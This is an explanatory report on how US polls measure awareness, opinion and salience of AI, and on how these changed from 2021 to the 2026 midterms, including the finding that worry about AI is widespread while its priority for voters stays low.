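# Public awareness of AI and whether a little-noticed issue can be shaped early

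## Awareness, opinion and salience, and how each is measured

Pollsters use separate questions to measure awareness, opinion and salience of artificial intelligence (AI). Awareness, or familiarity, is how much people say they have heard, read or know about AI. Opinion is what they think of it, including whether it will do good or harm, whether it is moving too fast and what the government should do about it. Salience is how much weight they give AI compared with other issues, for instance when asked to name the country's most important problem.

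Awareness, opinion and salience can each be high while the others are low. Someone may have heard a great deal about AI and have no view of it, or hold a firm view and never think of it on election day. An issue has low salience when few people rank it among their priorities or vote on it, even if they have opinions about it. AI still has low salience in the United States in late 2026, although nearly everyone has heard of it and most people are worried. Politicians will see a demand for regulation if they look only at the opinion figures, but little risk in doing nothing if they look only at the salience figures.

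### The questions themselves

Surveys usually measure awareness by asking some version of "how much have you heard". Pew Research Center, a Washington polling organisation, has done so for years. The University of Pennsylvania's polling team asked 1,320 US adults its own version in the summer of 2026. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 23% had heard, read or seen a great deal about AI, 20% a lot, 34% a moderate amount, 19% a little and 5% nothing at all.

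Opinion questions vary more. The best known, also a Pew series, asks whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Democrats and Republicans pick "more concerned than excited" at almost the same rate, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. Other questions ask about the pace of AI development or about policy. In an autumn 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In the same poll, eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

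Small changes in wording shift these answers. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a poll of 1,012 likely voters, 53% opposed a local data centre for "digital services" such as searches and video streaming, and 62% opposed one for AI. The choice of answers matters too. Echelon Insights offered no middle position, and 27% supported the AI data centre. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, polling at about the same time, let people say that they neither supported nor opposed new data centres in their area, and a quarter did. Opposition was 61%, close to Echelon's 62%, but support was only 14%. The samples and exact wording differ, so the comparison is loose, but a good part of the support in the Echelon poll seems to have been weak.

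The classic measure of salience is a question Gallup has asked since the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup (2026) asked it of 1,200 adults by telephone in July 2026. The results had no separate category for AI, and the closest one, "advancement of computers/technology", drew less than 0.5%.

### Why salience figures for AI run from under 1% to 35%

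Gallup asks an open question, in which people name an issue unprompted. Most political polls instead use a closed question, in which people choose from a list. A third kind has people judge separately whether each issue is important to their vote. AP-NORC used this kind in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports results from it.

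| What people had to do | Poll | AI | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a problem unprompted | Gallup, July 2026, adults | under 0.5% (computers and technology) | government and poor leadership, 28% |
| Pick one issue from a list of 16 | Echelon Insights, June 2026, likely voters | 1% | cost of living, 29% |
| Pick a first and a second issue from the same list | Echelon Insights, June 2026, likely voters | 4% | cost of living, 46% |
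| Say which issues are among the most important to their vote | AP-NORC in EconoTimes, October 2026, adults | 35% | the economy, 85% |

The open question gives the lowest figure because respondents have to think of AI by themselves, in competition with whatever has been on the news. The pollster then has to sort the answers, and "robots taking our jobs" might be counted under unemployment, technology or "other". This could hide some concern about AI in Gallup's results, though not very much, because "other" non-economic answers came to 4% in July. In June, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in a few words. It sorts answers with a tool built on Gemini, Google's AI model, and AI does not appear among its categories either.

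Choosing from a list reminds respondents of AI only if the pollster has included it. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) had no figure for AI in four rounds from February 2025 to February 2026. The survey added AI to the list in May 2026, and 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts chose it as the top priority for Congress. Puck (2026) published a July round of the 16-issue list in which AI had risen from 1% to 2% as a first choice. Such a small change means little, since the margin of error on the June round was 3.7 points.

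The number of answers a question allows also affects measured salience. If every voter considered AI the third most important issue, it would score zero on a question that allowed only one or two answers. AP-NORC (2025) has used an open question that allows up to five problems, so it can pick up issues of middling rank.

Rating questions don't make people choose between issues, so every issue gets a much higher figure. The economy scored 85% when AP-NORC let people mark as many issues as they liked. A few weeks later, when voters had to name a single most important issue, about four in ten chose the economy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Forcing a choice therefore cuts the economy's score by about half. AI drops much further, from the 35% who rate it important to something like 1% or 2% who put it first.

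The forced choice is the better guide to which issues could lose a politician a seat, since a voter has one vote per office and cannot divide it among ten concerns. Ratings are more useful for spotting an issue that could rise. They also pick up differences between parts of the subject. In October, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran, EconoTimes reported. Even in the ratings, AI ranked below the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, which led Gallup's list, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

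### Self-rated and tested knowledge

The question "How much have you heard about AI?" measures self-reported exposure. A knowledge test asks questions with right answers, such as which of several household products relies on AI. The two measures can give different results. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 91% of heavy AI users said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of people who had not used it in the past month. But using a chatbot every day doesn't teach people how companies train it or which laws apply to it.

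Self-ratings also depend on what people compare themselves with. The share who said they had heard "a great deal" about AI fell from 27% in the spring of 2026 to 23% in the summer. People can't have heard less in total by summer than they had by spring, so this small drop may be chance, or people may have been judging themselves against a subject that kept growing. Findings that "more familiar" people are more or less worried about AI usually apply to people who feel familiar with it, not necessarily to those who know more about it.

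### Repeated samples, panels and non-attitudes

Most polling trends come from asking a fresh set of people the same question each time and comparing the totals. A panel study goes back to the same people. Many pollsters also use "panel" for the standing pool from which they recruit, such as the American Trends Panel, which supplied all 3,554 respondents for Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026). Comparing two surveys drawn from one pool is still only a comparison of two samples, unless the analyst matches each person's earlier answer with the later one.

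The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,241 people in both spring and summer, as part of two larger samples. Between the two rounds, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 11.8 percentage points in the full samples (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 16.6) and by 12.5 points among those surveyed twice (9.0 to 16.1). The second interval is narrower because each person's summer answer is compared with their own spring answer. The rise among the same people also shows that some changed their minds, and that the increase wasn't simply due to more opponents being included in the summer sample.

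Panels can also expose non-attitudes, which are answers from people who had no settled opinion before the pollster asked. The political scientist Philip Converse made the idea famous in a 1964 essay, *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, which drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had tossed a coin. On one question, about leaving housing and electric power to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had really been changing their minds, the changes would have accumulated and the answers four years apart would have matched less well. Converse concluded that a small group held firm views and the rest were answering more or less at random.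 The political scientist Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions will produce the same inconsistency in people who do have opinions.

Both readings have some support in the Annenberg figures on AI. The correlation between a person's spring and summer answers, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 none, was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for local data centres. That is a long way from coin-tossing. It is also no worse than the 0.56 for how much people had heard about AI, which is a report about their own experience and ought to be fairly stable over four months. Some of the wobble must therefore come from the questions. (The 0.64 flatters the public a little, since it leaves out about 150 panel members, presumably those who were unsure in one round or the other.)

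Other answers seem to rest on less knowledge. In the spring round, only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Yet 22% of the same sample had heard little or nothing about AI, and a third could not say whether the federal government or the states should lead in regulating it. How prominently each question offered "not sure" may explain part of the gap. But it is unlikely that 99% of American adults had been following the government's record on AI. Many probably answered from a general feeling about technology or the government because they were asked for a judgment.

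### One poll worked through

The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI as an important issue.

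The 27% measures opinion, in this case a belief about the future. The 6% measures salience, under a fairly strict forced choice. None of the figures measures awareness. Simple subtraction fills in the rest of the picture:

| Share of all voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Extinction not likely, or unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
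| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

These numbers are consistent because they measure different things. A voter can expect AI to end the human race and still put rent and healthcare first. Of the voters who ranked AI in their top two (left-hand column), about two thirds did not call extinction likely, and presumably had something else in mind, such as jobs or data centres. Expecting extinction seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat AI as a priority. Roughly 7% of those who expected it put AI in their top two, against 5% or 6% of everyone else, and that difference could easily be due to rounding.

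The headline's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter who ranks AI third among issues is counted the same here as one who has never thought about it. "Could end humanity" is weaker than the "likely" in the text, and presumably far more people would say extinction is possible than likely. Jain's summary also gives no time span, and a voter who expects extinction in 300 years has little reason to vote on that basis in November.

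Jain attributes the gap to distance, because the danger stays theoretical as long as voters see no effect in their own lives. Jain compares this with abortion, where polls already showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationwide, was unpopular, but did not show how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did it. Jain may be right, but the figures would look the same if some of the 27% had non-attitudes, meaning they had never considered the question before seeing it in the poll, or if they believed no candidate on the ballot could do anything about it. One poll cannot separate these explanations. A settled but dormant belief could turn into votes very quickly after a shock, while a non-attitude could go in almost any direction, depending on who reaches the voter first.

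This raises two questions. Does greater awareness of AI change people's opinion of it? And who gains by acting before salience rises, while most voters have a view of AI but few base their vote on it?

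## How familiarity and salience have moved since 2021

The share of Americans who say they have heard a lot about AI nearly doubled between late 2022 and mid-2025, then almost stopped rising. The issue's salience did not rise with familiarity. In each of the first nine months of 2026, no more than 1% of adults told Gallup that computers or technology were the country's most important problem. At the midterm elections in November, voters' main concerns were the cost of living and the state of democracy.

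### Awareness climbed for three years, then flattened

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) has the clearest record of awareness, with five measurements of how much adults have heard or read about AI.

| Survey | A lot | A little | Nothing, or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 33% | 56% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 53% | 6% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 5% |
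| February 2026 | 48% | 48% | 4% |

The share of people answering "a lot" in Pew's surveys of AI awareness rose by seven points between surveys three times in a row, then by one point. Pew didn't space the surveys evenly, which makes year-by-year comparison awkward, but the first and last gaps were both about eight months, so the seven-point rise in the first can be compared with the one-point rise in the last.

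Some of that slowdown could come from a change in the question, because Pew dropped its short preamble in 2026. If the preamble had jogged people's memories, dropping it would have lowered the 2026 figure and hidden some growth. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's polling also showed no growth between the spring and summer of 2026, so the missing preamble probably explains only a little of the slowdown.

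Awareness in the loosest sense also has little room left to grow, since 96% have heard at least a little about AI. Growth in the share who have heard "a lot" must now come almost entirely from the 48% who have heard a little. Direct experience may not move many of them soon, because about half of adults never use a chatbot. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked these non-users about the next 12 months in *Americans and AI 2026*. Roughly seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start, and only 5% thought it highly likely. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason.

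Awareness of chatbots has grown faster than awareness of AI in general. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% to 44%, while the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 40% to 48%. Pew also asked what technology first came to mind when people thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, such as *The Terminator*. Much of what Americans have become aware of is therefore a product they can use on their phones, and this awareness doesn't imply that they see AI as dangerous or as an issue for Congress.

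Chatbot use has grown too. About a quarter of adults use a chatbot every day, and the share who reported using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year. That gain is approximate because Pew used to ask whether people had "ever used" ChatGPT, but in 2026 asked about several chatbots together. Self-rated knowledge has risen more slowly. In Gallup's surveys, 64% of Americans said they were knowledgeable about AI in 2024, and 70% said so in 2026.

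The first survey in Pew's series came about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the series has no reading from before the release. In late 2021, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 28 countries whether they had a good understanding of what AI is, and 64% agreed (*Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). In *Global Views on A.I.* (2023), which covered a slightly different set of countries, the figure was 67%. That is a rise of only three points over the period in which most people first saw a chatbot write an essay. Many people seem to have felt they understood AI before they had used anything like ChatGPT, which is a reason to be careful with self-ratings.

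Exposure varies far more between countries than those averages suggest. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew surveyed 25 countries and found that a median of 34% had heard a lot about AI. The figure was around half in Japan, Germany and France, but 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. The finding of near-universal awareness applies only to rich countries, and the same may be true of the plateau.

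### Few people name AI as a top problem

Gallup accepts more than one answer to its open question about the country's most important problem, so the monthly totals exceed 100%. The table compares technology, the closest category to AI, with some other answers from January to July 2026.

| Share of adults naming it | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers or technology | <0.5% | <0.5% | <0.5% | 1% | <0.5% | <0.5% | <0.5% |
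| War in the Middle East | 1% | <0.5% | 5% | 8% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Fuel or oil prices | <0.5% | <0.5% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Immigration | 10% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| Any economic problem | 28% | 25% | 32% | 32% | 37% | 36% | 28% |
| All answers added up | 140% | 135% | 133% | 134% | 133% | 137% | 133% |

In July, fewer than six of the 1,200 respondents (less than 0.5%) named technology, and some of them may have been thinking of phones or social media. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lists technology at 1% in both August and September.

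AI does little better when people can name several issues. In December 2025, AP-NORC let people name five issues the government should work on in the coming year. Immigration led with 44%, and taxes came tenth with 13%. AI wasn't in the top ten, so at most about 13% of people named it.

In April, Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff for *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Of these staff, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, while 6% chose AI or data centres, including 7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff. They judged voters about right, since 4% of likely voters put AI among their top two issues in the Echelon Insights poll in June.

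### Why issues rise and fall

Awareness can accumulate, since people can learn about a war without forgetting about AI, but an issue can only move up a list of concerns if others move down. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk built a theory on this competition in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). Newspapers have limited pages, committees can hold only so many hearings, and people can worry about only so much, so problems compete for attention, and a serious one can lose out to a more dramatic one.

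Gallup's table fits this fairly well. People gave between 1.3 and 1.4 answers each, however eventful the month. The share naming immigration doubled in February and had fallen by more than half by May. The war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began in February, raised the Middle East's share from under 0.5% to 8% in two months, and fuel prices rose with it. AI competed with these issues in 2026, and the same amount of public worry about it might have ranked higher in a quieter year.

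The war is also a good example of a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, defined the idea more narrowly in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must do harm, or reveal the possibility of greater harm, to an identifiable place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same time, which gives officials and lobbyists little chance to manage the news first.

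Birkland found that the size of a disaster didn't determine how much policy followed. After earthquakes, Congress heard from an established community of seismologists and engineers who already had proposals for reducing future damage. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and the discussion focused more on relief for the latest victims. Proposals on oil-spill liability already existed when the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 helped break a deadlock of about fifteen years over the issue, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

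Attention usually drains away after such events, and the economist Anthony Downs offered the best-known account of how. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. **The pre-problem stage.** The problem exists and may be severe. Experts and interest groups are alarmed, but most of the public isn't paying attention.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Often after a dramatic event, the public discovers the problem and believes that society can solve it quickly if it tries.
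3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and would require some of them to give something up. They also see that many people benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. **Gradual decline of interest.** Some people become discouraged, some feel threatened by the solutions and others get bored. Meanwhile another issue reaches its second stage.
5. **The post-problem stage.** The issue gets only occasional attention, though more than it had before the cycle began. Agencies and programmes set up during the peak often carry on working.

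Downs expected the cycle only for problems that directly hurt just a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and aren't exciting enough to hold an audience. AI meets the first two conditions reasonably well. Direct harm, such as losing a job to a chatbot, has so far affected a minority, while three in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues that chatbots help their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it. AI fits the third condition poorly, because new models keep appearing and film-makers have been making AI exciting for decades. Downs's argument therefore suggests that attention to AI will fall after each peak but revive more often than it did for issues such as air pollution.

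An obvious weakness of the theory is that its stages have no fixed length, so almost any rise and fall will fit if the observer can decide afterwards when each stage began. The theory is more useful for its specific predictions, especially the optimism of the second stage and the institutions that outlast the fifth.

### ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023

ChatGPT did more for awareness of AI than any other single event, but it doesn't fit Birkland's definition. It was released suddenly, but it had no identifiable victims and caused no disaster for a committee to investigate. People came across it over the following months and years, at work, at school or in the news, and Pew's figures also rose steadily, with no spike and decline. An event like this can make almost everyone aware of a technology without making it a political problem, which is roughly what Gallup found at the start of 2026,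 three years later.

The open letters of 2023, by contrast, were meant as warnings. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement's signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

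Both letters fell between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023. Awareness rose slightly faster over that interval, by about 0.9 points a month, than over the next two, when it rose by 0.6 or 0.7. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same months, and ChatGPT was still new to most people, so two surveys eight months apart can't isolate the letters' effect. Concern about AI rose far more steeply than awareness over the same period, which would make sense if the letters had changed the tone of the news people were already seeing without greatly enlarging its audience.

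By Birkland's standard, the letters were weak focusing events. They warned of a possible harm that had not happened and that threatened everyone, which can leave an issue without a particular political constituency. Officials still responded, and the British government held an international AI safety summit that November. A warning from prominent scientists and company heads can get governments' attention directly, without voters first naming the subject as a priority.

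Downs's second stage fits AI only in part, because polls show alarm but not the euphoric confidence that government will fix the problem. Gottfried and colleagues found that in February 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Judged by salience, AI is still in the first stage, since experts and campaigners are alarmed but hardly anyone else names it as a leading problem. In Downs's cycle, alarm and attention arrive together, but a large part of the public became worried about AI without giving it much priority.

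### The September 2026 surge

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety described a surge of public attention to AI risk in its newsletter that month. The Center follows the subject closely and wants people to pay attention to extinction risk, so it was likely to notice such a surge early and perhaps to overestimate it.

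The resignation came closer to a focusing event than the 2023 letters had. It was sudden, it centred on a named person, and officials and the public heard about it at the same time. It also suggested that greater harm might follow. But there was no visible damage and there were no identifiable victims, so news crews could film only the person who had resigned.

Pollsters were interested in AI in the weeks that followed. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,381 registered voters four questions about AI on 2–5 October, covering its pace, how much to regulate it, which party would handle it better and the best name for it. It is harder to tell whether the public had changed, and the available measures give little sign that it had.

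Gallup's open question provides limited evidence on salience. Technology stood at 1% in August, before Coxon resigned, and again in September. But Gallup began its September interviews on the first, so many of them may have come too early to catch any reaction. At these sample sizes, a reading of 1% is also compatible with a true figure of almost 2%, so a small rise could have gone unnoticed. The September figure therefore can't rule out a burst of concern later that month or in October. Any such burst had not put AI among voters' leading issues by the election in early November.

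Opinion doesn't show a clear jump either. In February, about two thirds of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. An AP-NORC poll from the last week of September, when the Coxon story should have been fresh, found an equivalent figure of 64%, according to Labow. The questions weren't identical. Roughly one in five of Pew's respondents were unsure, while nearly all of AP-NORC's took a position, which should have raised the September figure if anything. A Quinnipiac University poll from the same week found 86% in favour of independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes, but without an earlier reading of the same question, we can't tell how much of that support was new.

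The surge may have mattered more to people who were already following AI, including journalists, officials and AI company staff, than to the general public. National surveys of about a thousand people would miss a change confined to such a small group. The evidence on the general public is thin, but it suggests that the news did little to change the order of people's priorities.

### Where AI ranked at the midterms

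Americans voted on 3 November, within two months of the resignation. None of the main national polls put AI among the leading issues.

*Factbox-Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended the day before the election and asked for the top issue in deciding how to vote. Among registered voters, 48% chose the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, leaving about 13% for everything else. AI could have tied with immigration only if almost nobody in that last 13% had chosen healthcare, crime, the Iran war or any other issue. In the AP Voter Poll that PBS News published on election day, four in ten named the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues. The best guess for November is still the 1% to 2% who named AI as their first choice in the summer polls.

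AI did better when people rated each issue separately, but it remained well behind the leading issues. In AP-NORC's October poll, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 84% for the cost of living, 69% for healthcare and 64% for the Iran war. (These figures may cover only registered voters. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) gives 62% for the Iran war among all adults in what appears to be the same poll.) Familiar subjects also led other ratings. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reported that half of registered voters rated the economy "extremely important" and half said the same of healthcare.

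One reason may be that worried voters had no obvious way to act on their worry. In late September, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, Labow reported. In July, 51% told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. On healthcare costs, by contrast, 42% of registered voters trusted the Democrats and 22% the Republicans in a September poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, EconoTimes reported. Voters whose main concern was AI mostly couldn't see such a difference between the parties, so they had good reason to decide on other grounds.

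Data centres came closer to being an election issue. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42% of registered voters called limiting their construction very important or the most important issue, slightly more than the 38% who said so about keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports. A data centre has a specific location, neighbours and a planning application. These meet much of Birkland's definition, and extinction risk lacks them. Data centres featured in Ohio's Senate campaign, and in the exit poll published by CBS News (2026), the winner, Democrat Sherrod Brown, led among voters who opposed having one in their community. He also led among younger voters, independents and those who rated the economy badly. Many opponents presumably belonged to those groups and might have voted for him anyway.

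## What greater familiarity does to opinion

Americans became much more worried about AI between the end of 2022 and the middle of 2023. Overall worry has hardly changed since, although many more Americans have now heard a lot about AI. Heavy users think better of AI than people who avoid it, but that doesn't prove that using it improved their opinion, because early adopters of a technology are often keener on it to begin with. In an experiment on nanotechnology, balanced information split people according to their values but didn't change the average opinion.

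### Concern jumped once, then levelled off

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports six measurements of how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The last column shows the share who had heard a lot about AI.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | Heard a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
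| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | not available |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 26% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 33% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 48% (February) |

Nearly all the rise in concern came in under eight months, between December 2022 and August 2023. Over the next three years, the share who had heard a lot about AI grew by another 15 points, but concern ended at the same level as in August 2023. A change of wording can't explain the jump. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) records that the 2021 question had a longer introduction, but Pew had dropped it by December 2022, when concern was still at 38%.

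If hearing more about AI reliably made people more worried, concern should have kept rising after 2023. It stayed flat, which is evidence against a strong alarming effect but can't rule out a mild reassuring one. In August 2023, people who had heard a lot about AI were 11 points less likely to be mostly concerned than people who had heard a little. Even if hearing more caused that whole difference, moving 15% of adults from the second group to the first would lower the national figure by only 1.65 points (0.15 × 11), which is less than the 2026 survey's 1.8-point margin of error.

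The 2023 jump in concern must have come from greater worry at each level of familiarity, not from people moving into a more worried group as awareness grew. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) shows that, over eight months, the share who were mostly concerned rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. If concern within each group had stayed at its December level and only the sizes of the groups had changed, the national figure would have slipped from 38% to about 37%, because the group that grew was the less worried one. (This takes concern among people who had heard nothing to be about 46%, which is what the December totals imply.) The national figure actually rose by 14 points.

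What people heard about AI may have affected their opinions more than how much they heard. In December 2022, someone who had heard "a little" might have meant voice assistants and film recommendations. By the following August, the same answer could have included a chatbot that passed exams and a warning about extinction from the people who built it. The surveys don't show which of these changed opinion.

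Age groups also moved in opposite directions after 2023, which helped keep the total level. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Excitement among the under-30s has fallen from 25% to 11% since 2021. The share of all adults who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. The question on concern has only three answers, so someone who was already "more concerned than excited" in 2023 cannot report being more worried now.

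### Do people who know more about AI worry less?

It depends on whether "know more" means having heard more, using AI more or doing better on a test.

People who have heard more about AI are somewhat calmer, as the 2023 breakdown shows. They are also more excited, with 15% of those who had heard a lot mostly excited, compared with 8% of those who had heard a little. The pattern also appears outside the United States. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), reporting on Pew's survey of 25 countries, notes that men and highly educated people tend to be both more aware of AI and more excited about it, while women, older people and those with less education are more concerned. Comparing whole countries can suggest the opposite. In India, 14% had heard a lot about AI and 19% were mostly concerned, while in the United States both figures were around half. But the two countries differ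 in so many other ways that awareness may have little to do with the difference in concern.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's polling gives the best breakdown by use. It counts people as heavy users if they used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, as light users if they used it less often than that, and as non-users if they didn't use it at all. These are answers from the summer of 2026:

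| Share of each group | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the country to be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect it to be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Expect a negative impact on education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Expect a negative impact on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect a negative impact on privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
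| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users are far more hopeful than non-users about AI in general and about its effects on education and medical research. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the spring, 72% of heavy users expected a positive impact on medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. But the three groups have nearly identical views on jobs and privacy. One plausible reason is that people can see for themselves whether a chatbot explains algebra well, while daily use doesn't show them whether their employer plans to cut staff or what a company does with their data. Use also does little to reduce support for regulation, which nearly two thirds of heavy users favor.

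The pattern reverses when people are sorted by age instead of by use. In the same survey, 89% of adults under 30 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 69% of those 65 and over, but the younger group was also more likely to expect its impact on the country to be negative (47% against 30%). Pew Research Center found much the same in February: adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but those under 30 were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Concern about jobs may be part of the reason. Annenberg found that 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm employment, compared with 50% of those 65 and over, most of whom no longer work.

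People who use AI aren't necessarily calmer about all of its risks. In an early YouGov poll about possible causes of human extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The non-users were also less concerned about some of the other threats on the list, so they may worry less about the end of the world in general. People can also find a tool useful and think that its successors could be dangerous.

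Studies that test people's knowledge of AI give a different result again. *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), which combines data from several countries with six further studies, found that people who knew less about AI were typically more inclined to use it. Most people expect the opposite. The less knowledgeable were not more receptive because they thought AI was more capable or more ethical.

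Longoni and her two coauthors explain the link by awe. To someone who doesn't know how a language model works, a machine that does something apparently human, such as writing a poem, can seem magical. Knowing that it predicts one word after another takes some of the magic away. In keeping with this, the usual pattern didn't hold for tasks that people didn't think of as needing distinctly human qualities. The paper, which appeared in a marketing journal, concludes that explaining AI to customers may make them less keen to use it.

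But people can be receptive to AI without approving of it. A student may have a chatbot write every essay and still think AI is bad for the country. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative. The literacy studies also make heavy users' optimism harder to interpret, because it could come from understanding AI or from being impressed by it.

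### How users can be calmer while the public grows more worried

The national trend and the differences between individuals can both be true. Even if users are calmer than non-users and there are more of them every year, the public as a whole need not be calming down, as a made-up example with 100 people shows.

| | Heavy users | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | 2 of 10 worried (20%) | 36 of 90 worried (40%) | 38 of 100 |
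| Later year | 14 of 35 worried (40%) | 39 of 65 worried (60%) | 53 of 100 |

In both years, heavy users are 20 points less likely to worry than everyone else. Their number more than triples, yet the total number of worried people rises from 38 to 53. Had the two rates stayed at 20% and 40%, the growth in use would have cut the total to 33 (7 heavy users and 26 others). But something else, such as bad news about AI, raised the rate in each group by 20 points, which easily outweighed the five-point drop. Someone who compared only the two groups would conclude that more use reduces public worry, while the totals alone would suggest that it increases worry.

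Even the five-point improvement is a generous estimate, because it assumes that people who start using AI will worry only as much as current users do. Current users may have been less worried all along. People who stop using AI can also change the average opinion of each group. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, the share expecting AI to harm the country rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users. Non-users also grew from 16% to 21% of adults, while heavy users shrank from 38% to 34%. If some people who disliked AI stopped using it, non-users as a group would have become more negative and the remaining users more positive, even if nobody had changed their mind. The groups are small enough that chance could explain these changes, but people do move between them. The correlation between a person's spring and summer reports of how often they used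 AI was only 0.66.

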